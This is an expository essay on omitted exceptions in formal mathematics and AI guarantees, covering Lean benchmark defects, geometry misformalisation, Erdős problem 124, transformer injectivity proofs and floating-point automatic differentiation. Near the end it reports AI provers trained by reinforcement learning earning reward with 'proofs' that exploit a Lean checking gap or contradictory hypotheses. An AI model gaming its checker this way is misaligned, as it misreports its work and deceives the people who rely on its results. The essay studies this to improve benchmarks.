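A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, therefore sets x/0 to 0 for every x. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives further examples: the square root of −1 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. Functions extended this way are usually called "totalised". They don't make Lean inconsistent, because the theorems about them include the conditions that the definitions omit. For example, the theorem that x/x = 1 has the hypothesis x ≠ 0. Totalising lets people write x/y in a formula without first proving that y ≠ 0.

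The drawback is that a formula can have a value where it has no meaning. The earlier formula k = (x² + y² − x)/2y gives the centre (½, k) of the circle through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (x, y). Someone might state in Lean that (½, k) is equally far from (0, 0) and (x, y), but forget to require y ≠ 0. The statement compiles, meaning that Lean finds no error in its grammar or types, but it is false. For the point (3, 0), Lean evaluates k = 6/0 as 0, and (½, 0) is ½ away from (0, 0) and 2½ away from (3, 0). A reader who saw the formula on paper would notice the division by zero and add the condition.

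Some Mathlib definitions require proof that the input isn't degenerate. To write down the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners, for example, a user must prove that the corners don't lie on a line. But many conditions aren't enforced this way. *Euclean* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean, and lists conditions that ordinary wording leaves out. "Line AB" presupposes that A and B differ, a circle has a positive radius, and "P is on segment AB" often means that P lies strictly between A and B.

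The system's tests show that compiling is a poor indicator of whether a statement includes such conditions. In one version, a language model had to sketch an informal proof before writing the Lean statement, which led it to add more conditions about the positions of points. The number of statements that compiled fell slightly, from 500 to 480 out of 960. But when human judges compared the two versions on 30 problems, they found 7 where only the version with the sketch produced a faithful statement and 3 where only the version without it did. In a separate evaluation of 180 problems, the judges accepted the system's first attempt in 49%, although every statement compiled.

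### A search for proofs and counterexamples

*MECHGEO* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a translator with a prover that also looks for counterexamples. In the first stage, a language model expresses the problem in a small geometric language, and a fixed set of rules translates the result into Lean. Another language model then grades the Lean statement as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent with the original problem. This grade makes up 70% of a score, and the rest depends on whether the original problem mentions the points that the translation uses. The system accepts any score of at least 0.6 out of 1, so a grade of "consistent" is enough on its own. This stage does not look for a figure that would make the statement false.

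In the second stage, the prover sees only the Lean statement and tries to prove or refute it. It plans a geometric proof and converts the harder steps into polynomial equations. If a step has hypotheses p₁ = 0, ..., pₙ = 0 and conclusion q = 0, a computer algebra program looks for polynomials c₁, ..., cₙ with

q = c₁p₁ + ... + cₙpₙ.

This is the same kind of identity as the one that proved the parallelogram theorem, and Lean can check it by multiplying out. To refute a statement, the prover usually gives coordinates for every point, and Lean checks that the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails, which makes the refutation as certain as a proof.

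Shen and colleagues ran the system on 43 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prover proved 29 of the generated statements and refuted the other 14. Its counterexamples typically showed that a statement lacked a non-degeneracy condition or a condition on the order of points. Experts repaired the 14 statements by hand, and the prover then proved all of them.

For a set of 200 problems that includes those 43, three experts voted on whether each generated statement was faithful. They had to consider which figures the statement allowed, as well as its hypotheses and conclusion. The prover then worked on all 200.

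| Experts' verdict | Proved | Refuted | Neither in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |

The prover refuted 22 of the 157 statements that the experts had approved, or one in seven. Shen and colleagues attribute these misses to degeneracy and order errors, which are easy to overlook because people read a geometry problem with the intended diagram in mind. A search for counterexamples can't detect a statement that is true but mistranslates the original problem. The table shows 17 such statements, which the experts had rejected and the prover proved.

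Leaving out a condition is sometimes harmless. Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO places two points strictly inside certain triangles, but the generated Lean statement also lets them lie on the edges. The prover proved this more general statement, which implies the original. A writer who adds conditions only in response to counterexamples is therefore less likely to exclude too much, as Wu's method did with right-angled triangles.

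### A parallelogram with two corners in one place

Problem 2 of the 2007 IMO is among the 14 refuted statements. ABCD is a parallelogram, and BCED is a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle. A line through A crosses the segment DC at a point F between its ends and meets the line BC at G. EF, EG and EC are equal. The task is to prove that the line through A bisects the angle DAB.

The generated statement expressed "parallelogram" by requiring AB to be parallel to CD and AD to be parallel to CB. Its version of "parallel", like the usual equation for parallel lines, also holds when a side has length zero. The prover found a counterexample with such a side.

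Point E is at (3/4, 1). The other points lie on the horizontal axis, with D at 0, A at 1/5, F and G both at 1/2, and B and C both at 1.

Every hypothesis holds:

- AB and CD both lie along the horizontal axis. AD does too, and CB is the zero vector, so both pairs of sides count as parallel.
- B and C coincide, so B, C, E and D are only three different points. They don't lie on a line, so a circle passes through them.
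- F lies strictly between D and C.
- F and G coincide, so A, F and G lie on a line. So do B, C and G, because B and C coincide.
- The squared distance from E to F is 1/16 + 1, and the squared distance from E to C is the same.

D is to the left of A, and F and B are to the right. Angle DAF is therefore 180° and angle FAB is 0°, so line AF doesn't bisect angle DAB.

The repaired statement requires that three of the corners not lie on one line. Parallel sides then force ABCD to be a genuine parallelogram, and the prover proved the statement. A stricter translation of "parallelogram" would also have excluded this figure. If the vectors AB and DC must be equal, then B = C implies A = D, which the generated statement already ruled out.

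Shen and colleagues also tested 14 geometry statements from Lean-IMO-Bench, a benchmark on which the best earlier system had proved two. Their prover proved 12 and refuted the other two, so 12 was the highest possible score on the benchmark as published. One of the false statements concerned a circle touching two sides of a triangle, but allowed it to touch the extensions of the sides instead. The other defined a point T as a second intersection of two circles. In some positions the two circles are the same, and then every point on them except the first intersection fits the definition of T.

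### Figures drawn at random

AlphaGeometry, a geometry prover that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and its rewritten version Newclid (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) both start from a numerical figure. The user describes the problem as a series of constructions, and the program chooses random coordinates that fit them. It then checks numerically whether the goal is true in that figure. If not, it tries again with new coordinates. AlphaGeometry could repeat this forever on a false goal, while Newclid stops after 10,000 attempts. The program looks for a proof only after a figure passes this check.

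The figure supplies information that the formal language lacks. For example, its coordinates distinguish inner from outer angle bisectors. Sicca and colleagues explain that random retries also help with conditions the language can't express, such as a point lying inside a triangle. If the figures that satisfy the condition have positive measure, enough attempts will find one.

Drawing a figure first is a sensible check against typing errors, since a goal that is false in every figure never passes. But it misses two kinds of omission. First, random coordinates almost never produce a degenerate case that has measure zero among the possible choices, so the check won't reveal that the statement is false there. Second, the program retries to find a figure in which the goal is true, whereas testing the statement requires searching for one in which it is false. If the goal is true in only one random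 figure in a thousand, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The program then works with a figure that satisfies the missing condition, while the statement still omits it.

A proof can also depend on which intersection point is chosen. AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 2 of the 2009 IMO uses an extra point D, described as an intersection of two circles. The circles intersect twice, and the program picked one intersection at random without recording which. Sicca and colleagues found that two steps of the proof are false for the other intersection, and that the program would not have found a solution with it. Newclid now includes triangle orientation in the hypotheses of its rules about similar and congruent triangles, so its proofs show where they rely on such a choice.

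### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Missing conditions also affect measurements of AI provers' ability. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), with about 10,000 statements in all. Some of their programs look for risky patterns, such as division. When a program finds a division, it tries to prove that the denominator can't be zero, and reports the statement only if it can't find a proof. Other programs search for counterexamples or for hypotheses that contradict one another.

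The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers, and some of these are false alarms. About 398 findings come with a certificate that Lean can check. Of these, 79 are counterexamples. Another 199 are unrelated to degenerate cases and arise because ProverBench declared many of its problems as axioms, so a prover could "solve" one by citing the problem itself. The totals count some defects several times because several of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same collection, so they show that such defects are common but don't give an error rate.

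An early version of one CombiBench problem had the same sort of defect as the IMO statement. Given 997 points in the plane, with the midpoint of every pair coloured red, the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean statement did not require the 997 points to be distinct, and if they all coincide, there is only one red point.

In a FormalMath problem, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers reverses the answer. Let M contain the numbers a² + 1 and N the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. But the Lean statement uses natural numbers, where a negative difference becomes 0, so b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3. N then consists of 5, 10, 17 and so on, while M still begins with 2, so N is contained in M instead of the other way around.

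A missing exclusion can also make a theorem too easy. In another FormalMath problem, a sequence satisfies the condition that, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version also assumes the sum formula for n = 0. Mathlib's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies this assumption, so the theorem is vacuously true, and a proof can derive the contradiction without addressing the original problem.

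Unprovable statements can lower a prover's score, while statements weaker than intended can raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of them, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In ProofNet, where some statements were weaker than intended, repairs lowered the scores of the provers they tested. In a collection with both kinds of defect, the errors could offset each other and produce a plausible score. However, the 20 problems are a small sample made up only of defective ones, so they don't show how far off a typical published score is.

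### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, hundreds of which Erdős left unsolved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean.

The problem starts from several different bases d₁, ..., dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

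1/(d₁ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers, one for each base, whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In these bases, 25 can be written as 13 + 5 + 7, because 13 is 111 in base 3, 5 is 11 in base 4 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a collection of conjectures written in Lean, states both the version that Aristotle proved and a harder one. The first allows every power of each base, including d⁰ = 1. The harder version allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, where k is at least 1, so the last digit of each chosen number has to be 0. If all the bases are even, the harder version produces only even sums, so it can be true only with a further condition on the bases.

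In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős posed in at least one source, and that the Lean statement matched it. Erdős published this easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. The original 1996 paper poses a harder version, which Aristotle's proof does not appear to address. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalisation, which is too strong on Bloom's account, because the Lean statement correctly translated the 1997 wording. It would still be a mistake to report the proof as a solution to the problem in the 1996 paper.

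The same issue arises on a larger scale without Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of its candidate solutions. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed the problem Erdős evidently meant. The other 50 answered a different question, often a trivial one. Most of these cases came from ambiguous terms, partly because the system had not received the website's list of definitions, so not all of them involve a missing exception. In one case, though, the website had copied the problem accurately and Erdős's own wording was flawed.

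### Search as a test and as a source of reward

These cases suggest that a strong search tends to find whatever a statement leaves open, which is useful when the goal is to test the statement. The 22 refutations in the MechGeo experiment identified errors that three experts had missed, and each came with a specific figure that showed what to repair. The experts still had to decide on the repair, because a counterexample shows that some condition is missing but not which of several possible conditions the author intended.

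A failed search is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search is. When Shen and colleagues used a weaker language model in the same prover, it proved 67 of the 200 statements instead of 145. A statement whose hypotheses are too strong or contradictory may also well be true, in which case even a perfect search finds no counterexample. Testing for those errors requires a different search, such as looking for any case that satisfies all the hypotheses.

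The same ability becomes a problem if the search earns a reward for every accepted proof, because a proof from contradictory hypotheses earns as much as a proof of the intended theorem. The checking software can have gaps too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command could report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point to at least three such "proofs" from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. They predict that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to establish that, but they show that a prover can benefit from a gap its developers didn't know about.

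Specifications of AI systems need the same kind of test, but a counterexample can mean either that the system is faulty or that the specification lacks a necessary exception. For example, if a specification requires local robustness at every input, a classifier will always violate it near the border between classes. The specification should be changed to allow for those failures. If the classifier gives an unstable answer on a clear photograph, however, the classifier itself needs to be improved.

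Epoch AI has a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems in Lean, all open in August 2026, and accepts either a proof or a disproof of each. Omitting one condition from the formal statement of a hard problem could therefore make it easy to disprove, and the disproof would still count as a success. Benchmark designers can reduce this risk by searching for counterexamples to the statements before scoring, and by having a mathematician read any surprisingly short solution.

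## When the exceptions of an AI guarantee have measure zero

The argument for ignoring exceptions depends on their having zero or tiny measure. For some AI guarantees, one can prove that the measure is exactly zero without finding any exceptions, because every exception solves an equation whose solutions have measure zero. One example is a theorem that language models almost surely have different internal states for different prompts. But most safety specifications are inequalities, such as "the output is at most 2". If a network whose output varies continuously violates such an inequality anywhere, it does so on a region with positive volume.

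### Zero everywhere or almost nowhere

A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, unless it is zero everywhere. A nonzero polynomial in several variables can have infinitely many roots, but they still form a set of measure zero. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero on a circle, which has no area.

To see why, take any polynomial in x and y that isn't zero everywhere, and group its terms by powers of x. The coefficients are then polynomials in y, and at least one of them is zero for only finitely many y. For every other y, the polynomial has finitely many roots on the horizontal line at height y. Almost every horizontal line therefore meets the zero set in a set of length zero, so the zero set has no area. The same argument extends to any number of dimensions by adding one variable at a time.

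The result extends to real-analytic functions, such as sine and the exponential function, which near every point equal a convergent power series, a kind of polynomial with infinitely many terms. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that such a function, on a connected domain, is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. If the function and all its derivatives were zero at some point, the power series there would be zero, and so would the function throughout the domain. So if the function is not zero everywhere, then at each root either the function or one of its derivatives is zero but has a non-zero gradient. The points where this holds for a given derivative, or for the function itself, form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space, which has no volume. Since there are only countably many derivatives, countably many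 such surfaces cover all the roots, and together they still have no volume. *The probability of entanglement* (2007) proves the same fact by slicing.

Both conditions are necessary. If the domain consists of two separate intervals, a function can be 0 on one and 1 on the other. Having derivatives of every order is not enough either, since the function that equals e^(−1/x) for positive x and 0 elsewhere has them and is zero on half the line.

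If a real-analytic function on a connected domain is non-zero at even one point, it is non-zero almost everywhere. Such a point is called a witness.

### How few random figures can settle a theorem

A computer picks random numbers from a finite list, so its chance of hitting a root is small rather than zero. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits that chance. Let f be a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere, and choose each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S with |S| elements. Then

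probability that f = 0 ≤ d/|S|.

Suppose a colour is chosen at random, with 256 levels each of red, green and blue. The polynomial "red minus green" has degree 1 and is zero with probability 1/256, which is the highest probability possible for a nonzero polynomial of degree 1 over these colours.

The parallelogram theorem shows how useful this is. The free variables u₁, u₂ and u₃ determine the fourth corner (u₁ + u₂, u₃) and the crossing point of the diagonals, which is halfway to that corner from A. Substituting these coordinates into the conclusion f gives an expression of degree at most 2. For example, with u₁ = 4, u₂ = 2 and u₃ = 6, the corner is (6, 6), the crossing point is (3, 3), and f = 36 − 36 − 36 + 36 = 0. Suppose a program picks the three variables at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000. If f were not zero everywhere, one figure would give f = 0 with probability at most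 2/1,000, and three independent figures would all do so with probability at most 8 in a billion.

A slightly larger test can prove that a polynomial is zero everywhere. If the polynomial has degree at most 2 in each of three variables, it is enough to check that it is zero at all 27 combinations of the values 1, 2 and 3.

These tests require exact arithmetic and a known limit on the degree, and they assume that the free variables determine the rest of the figure. The statement about two crossing circles from Kovács and colleagues is true only if E and F are different crossing points. It would fail every test if the program always picked the upper point for both, and pass every test if the program always picked different points. Random figures therefore settle the statement only for the component from which the program draws them. Kovács and colleagues note that the ambiguity disappears if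 the user can enter the coordinates 1 and ±√2 exactly, but they consider exact computation with such numbers unrealistic.

### Language models almost surely keep prompts apart

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Most current models are transformers, which process these lists in layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position draw information from earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from the list that the final layer produces at the last position, which this section calls the final state. A collision occurs when two different prompts have exactly the same final state.

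Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability one, no two prompts within a model's length limit collide. The result holds when the model's parameters are drawn at random from any distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and the model is then trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. A function without collisions is called injective.

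This result holds even though several steps inside a transformer discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not injective on arbitrary numerical inputs, and counts them as invertible only if the inputs are restricted to actual language. The two results are compatible because the possible prompts are a finite set of isolated points. Similarly, the shadow of a solid ball merges many of its points, but the shadows of a thousand scattered points stay separate unless the light happens to shine exactly along a line through two of them.

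**Analyticity.** Fix two different prompts s and t, and let θ stand for all the model's parameters. Write r(s; θ) for the final state on prompt s, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖²,

the squared distance between the two final states. A transformer computes its states with sums, products, exponentials, divisions by positive numbers and a smooth function between layers. All of these are real-analytic, and so are their combinations. The function h is therefore zero for every θ or only on a set of measure zero.

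To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues construct a witness, a single θ for which the final states differ. For prompts that differ in their last token or their length, they set the internal weights to zero, so the network passes its input through unchanged. The final state is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and they choose the embeddings and position vectors so that the two prompts get different sums.

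If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, let i be the first position where they differ. Nikolaou and colleagues assign a marker vector to the first prompt's token at i and to the shared last token, and zero to all other tokens. They then set the attention so that the last position puts most of its weight on position i (three quarters is enough). Position i has the marker in the first prompt but not in the second, so the final states differ.

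As printed, this construction fails in a degenerate case. For the prompts "a b" and "b b", both tokens receive the marker, and the final states coincide. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes the proof, because only b then receives the marker.

Each pair of prompts collides only on a set of parameters with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. Parameters drawn at random from a distribution with a density therefore avoid all collisions with probability one.

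**Training.** A gradient descent step replaces θ with

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size and L is the loss, a measure of the model's errors. In principle, a step could push a whole region of parameters onto the collision set. With a single parameter and L = θ²/2, for example, a step with η = 1 sends every θ to 0. A step with η = ½ only halves θ, so parameters that were spread out remain spread out. The difference is that the derivative of φ, which is 1 − η here, is zero in the first case.

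With many parameters, the determinant of φ's matrix of derivatives takes the place of this derivative. It is real-analytic too, so one witness again suffices. Nikolaou and colleagues set every parameter to zero, where the determinant is

(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ.

Here d is the dimension of the final state, and w is the uniform distribution over tokens minus the training example's token distribution. The norm of w is less than 1, so the determinant is positive for every η between 0 and 1. Outside a set of measure zero, each step therefore only stretches or bends the space around θ, so it can't concentrate positive probability on a set of measure zero.

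von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves a version of the result for every layer and lists training practices that this argument doesn't cover. They include clipping weights or gradients to a maximum size and updating parameters at low precision. If a program resets every weight above 1 to exactly 1, for instance, it moves a region with positive volume onto a boundary without any. Such practices need not cause collisions, but the proof no longer excludes them.

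### The exceptions are models, not prompts

The measure in this theorem is over parameters, so each member of the exception set E is a whole model. A model outside E has no collisions, but one in E may have many. For example, if two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other never changes the final state, so every prompt that contains either token collides with another prompt. The fact that the set of such models has measure zero doesn't help someone who is using one.

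The theorem also doesn't show that any particular model is injective. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as meeting the theorem's conditions and concludes that each table of the model's internal states comes from exactly one input. But GPT-2 is a single setting of the parameters, and a result that holds with probability one can still fail for that setting. Von Strauss shows that the injective settings form an open set, so a small enough change to an injective model can't create a collision. To apply this to a given model, we would need to know that it is injective and how small the change must be.

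Nikolaou and colleagues name several exceptions, including a model with two identical token embeddings and a model with two identical position vectors whose other weights are tuned to suppress any remaining information about position. They say that both require deliberate engineering, but a developer could produce the first through an ordinary shortcut, by adding two tokens to a trained model's vocabulary and starting both at the average of the existing embeddings. The parameters then no longer come from a distribution with a density, and prompts that differ only in which of the two tokens they use collide until further training separates them.

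The other exceptions they name are non-smooth functions between layers, such as ReLU, and quantisation, which rounds numbers to a small set of values. ReLU is not real-analytic, so the proof doesn't apply to transformers that use it, although those transformers may still be injective. This restriction excludes few current designs, since all 18 models in Nikolaou and colleagues' survey use real-analytic functions.

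### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model or layer. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end. In a second test, they added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest final states. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

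These results agree with the theorem, but they cover a tiny share of the possible prompts. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such as Mistral-7B, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of exactly ten tokens.

On a real computer, some collisions must exist if the model accepts long enough prompts. The final state of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. If each has 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. The vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives more than 2⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, and the model accepts much longer ones, so some prompts must share a state. Nobody is likely to meet such a pair by chance, but "no collisions" can be strictly true only of the theoretical network. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem from internal states to the model's output probabilities, also notes that real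 parameters have finite precision. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to bound how many different outputs a transformer can produce from prompts of a fixed length.

Coarser rounding makes collisions easy to find. Von Strauss rounded the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at 8 bits per number and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none when they rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits, but rounding the weights leaves the states at higher precision. Models with rounded weights also form a finite set, which has measure zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

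The theorem matters in practice mainly for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the internal states at all its positions. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the matching state, then repeats this at each later position. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits these states handles a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. The recovery experiments support this better than the theorem does, because two states in an injective model could still be so close that noise hides the difference.

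*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) extends the theorem to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. The paper shows that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered state exactly. The same caution applies here, because some prompt might still produce a state close enough to have the same effect.

### A spike that random tests miss

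The values of a real-analytic function on a small region determine its values everywhere else. A ReLU network is less constrained, because its graph consists of flat pieces and one piece can change while distant ones stay the same. Three ReLUs are enough to build a function that is zero except on a narrow spike:

s(x) = [ReLU(x − a + w) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w)] / w.

Below a − w, all three terms are zero. The function rises to 1 at x = a and falls back to 0 at a + w, beyond which the three terms cancel. It is non-zero only on an interval of width 2w, so it is neither zero everywhere nor zero only on a set of measure zero.

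Suppose a specification requires the output to be 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1, and w is one billionth. A random input hits the spike with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹. The chance that a million independent tests all miss it is

(1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.998.

A 95% chance of at least one hit would take about 1.5 billion tests.

With more inputs, the spike doesn't have to be so narrow. Take 20 inputs between 0 and 1, and let w = 0.05, so that each s is non-zero on a tenth of the range. The function

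ReLU(s(x₁) + ... + s(x₂₀) − 19)

reaches 1 at the centre of the spike, but it is zero unless all 20 terms are positive. The spike therefore occupies at most 10⁻²⁰ of the volume.

Reading the weights works much better than random testing here. The one-input function can bend only at a − w, a and a + w and is straight in between, so checking these three points and the two ends of the range is enough to tell whether it meets the specification. Verifiers use this structure, although a large network has far too many linear pieces to check one by one.

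Replacing ReLU with a real-analytic function wouldn't make random testing reliable. The function e^(−(x − a)²/w²) is real-analytic and never zero, but at a distance of 10w from a it is below 10⁻⁴³. Any test that tolerates tiny errors would accept it as zero except very close to a. Random testing works for low-degree polynomials because the degree limits how many roots they can have, but real-analytic functions in general have no such limit.

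### Inequalities fail on whole regions or not at all

Suppose a specification requires g(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a domain D, where g is continuous. For example, if the output must be at most 2, g(x) is 2 minus the output. ReLU networks and transformers are continuous functions of their numerical inputs, so this g is continuous for them.

Now suppose the network violates the specification at a point x₀ inside D, with g(x₀) = −c for some positive c. Because g is continuous, it changes by less than c/2 within some distance r of x₀, and we can choose r small enough that the ball of radius r around x₀ lies inside D. Then g(x) < −c/2 throughout the ball, so the violations fill a positive volume. If D is a box, this also holds when x₀ is on its surface, because part of the ball still lies inside D.

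The set of violations is therefore either empty or has positive volume. If such a specification holds almost everywhere, it holds everywhere, so the first premise is true in its "zero" form only when there are no violations.

If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, a violation of size c extends at least c/L in every direction within D. The violations can have positive volume and still be extremely hard to find. For images of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a cube of violations with side 0.2 has a volume of only about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, so random tests spread evenly over all images would almost certainly never find it.

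Continuity also makes some proofs easier. If a verifier cuts the domain along a diagonal and proves the inequality on both sides, it doesn't need to check the diagonal separately. The same is true of equations between continuous quantities, because quantities that differ at a point also differ nearby. The altitudes of a right-angled triangle therefore meet, even though Wu's method excluded that case, because triangles without a right angle come arbitrarily close to it and the altitudes move continuously with the corners.

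This argument does not cover the flattened parallelogram. Its crossing point O was at 0 on the axis, whereas proper parallelograms close to it have crossing points near 1.5. Geometric theorems can have thin exceptions in the space of free variables because, at some values, those variables no longer determine the rest of the figure. A network always computes one output for each input, so a continuous network has no such gaps.

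### Guarantees that can have thin exceptions

An AI guarantee can still have thin exceptions if it fails exactly where some equation holds. This happens in several situations:

- **Two quantities must differ.** Injectivity is of this kind, and so is the condition that a denominator isn't zero. A strict inequality can also fail on a thin set. For example, x² > 0 fails only at 0.
- **One class must have the highest score.** This fails where scores tie. If the scores are real-analytic, two classes tie only on a thin set unless their scores are equal everywhere. With ReLU, ties can fill a region: the scores max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 0.2 − x) are both zero for every x from 0.2 to 0.5.
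- **The network must have a gradient.** A ReLU network can lack one only along its folds. Whether software computes the right derivative elsewhere is a separate question.
- **The parameters must avoid a special set.** Random initialisation does this with probability one if its distribution has a density and the set has measure zero.

In each case, someone has to prove that the equation doesn't hold throughout any region. If the function is real-analytic on a connected domain, it is enough to find one point where the equation fails. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the proof needs such a point in every linear piece.

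## Exceptions in computer arithmetic

A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and a finite set has measure zero among the real numbers. A theorem that holds almost everywhere may therefore fail at every number a machine can store. For example, almost every real number is irrational, but every number in a computer's standard format is rational. Conversely, a property that fails only at x = 1/3 has no exceptions on such a machine, because the format can't represent 1/3 exactly. The second premise, that the machine computes in the space to which the measure applies, is therefore false for practically every AI system. How much this matters depends on the guarantee.

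The standard format is floating point, which stores a number as a sign, a string of binary digits and a power of 2. A 32-bit number ("single precision") has 24 significant binary digits, and a 64-bit number ("double precision") has 53. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their magnitude. In single precision it is about 10⁻⁷ just above 1, and 2 just above 2²⁴. About half of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers lie between −1 and 1, so counting the machine numbers in an interval gives a very different measure from its length.

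### Gradients at machine numbers

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives that gradient descent needs. It breaks a program into simple steps and combines the known derivative of each step using the chain rule. The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and it doesn't exist at 0. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common software libraries, use 0 as the derivative at that point.

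Automatic differentiation can return a wrong answer even where the function as a whole has a derivative. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, automatic differentiation uses 0 as the derivative of both ReLUs and returns 0. No single value d for ReLU's derivative at 0 gives the right answer for both this program and ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. The first would return 2d, which is correct only for d = ½, and the second would return d² + d, which is ¾ for d = ½.

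For a large class of programs, mathematicians had proved that automatic differentiation is wrong at most on a set of measure zero. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, point out that it could still be wrong at every machine number, and construct a program for which it is. Let M be the set of machine numbers. For each c in M, let

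g_c(x) = ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x).

This equals x − c, but automatic differentiation gives its derivative as 0 at x = c and 1 elsewhere. Now choose any number k except 0, and let

f(x) = x + k · Σ (g_c(x) − x),

where the sum runs over all c in M. Each bracket equals −c, so f(x) is x plus a constant, and its derivative is 1. At a machine number x, automatic differentiation gives −1 as the derivative of the bracket with c = x, and 0 for all the others. It therefore returns 1 − k. With k = 2 the result is −1 at every machine number, so gradient descent would always move in the wrong direction. (Lee and colleagues use slightly different coefficients, which as printed don't give exactly the derivative they state, but the idea is the same.)

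This program needs over 8 billion ReLUs for 32-bit numbers, so nobody would write it by accident. But the measure-zero theorem still holds for it, because its exceptions are finitely many points. Any conclusion about a real machine requires a further argument about which numbers are the exceptions.

### What bias parameters repair

A neuron typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Lee and colleagues fix the input data and treat the network's output as a function of its parameters. They distinguish the incorrect set of parameter settings, where the network has a derivative but automatic differentiation returns a different value, from the non-differentiable set, where the network has no derivative.

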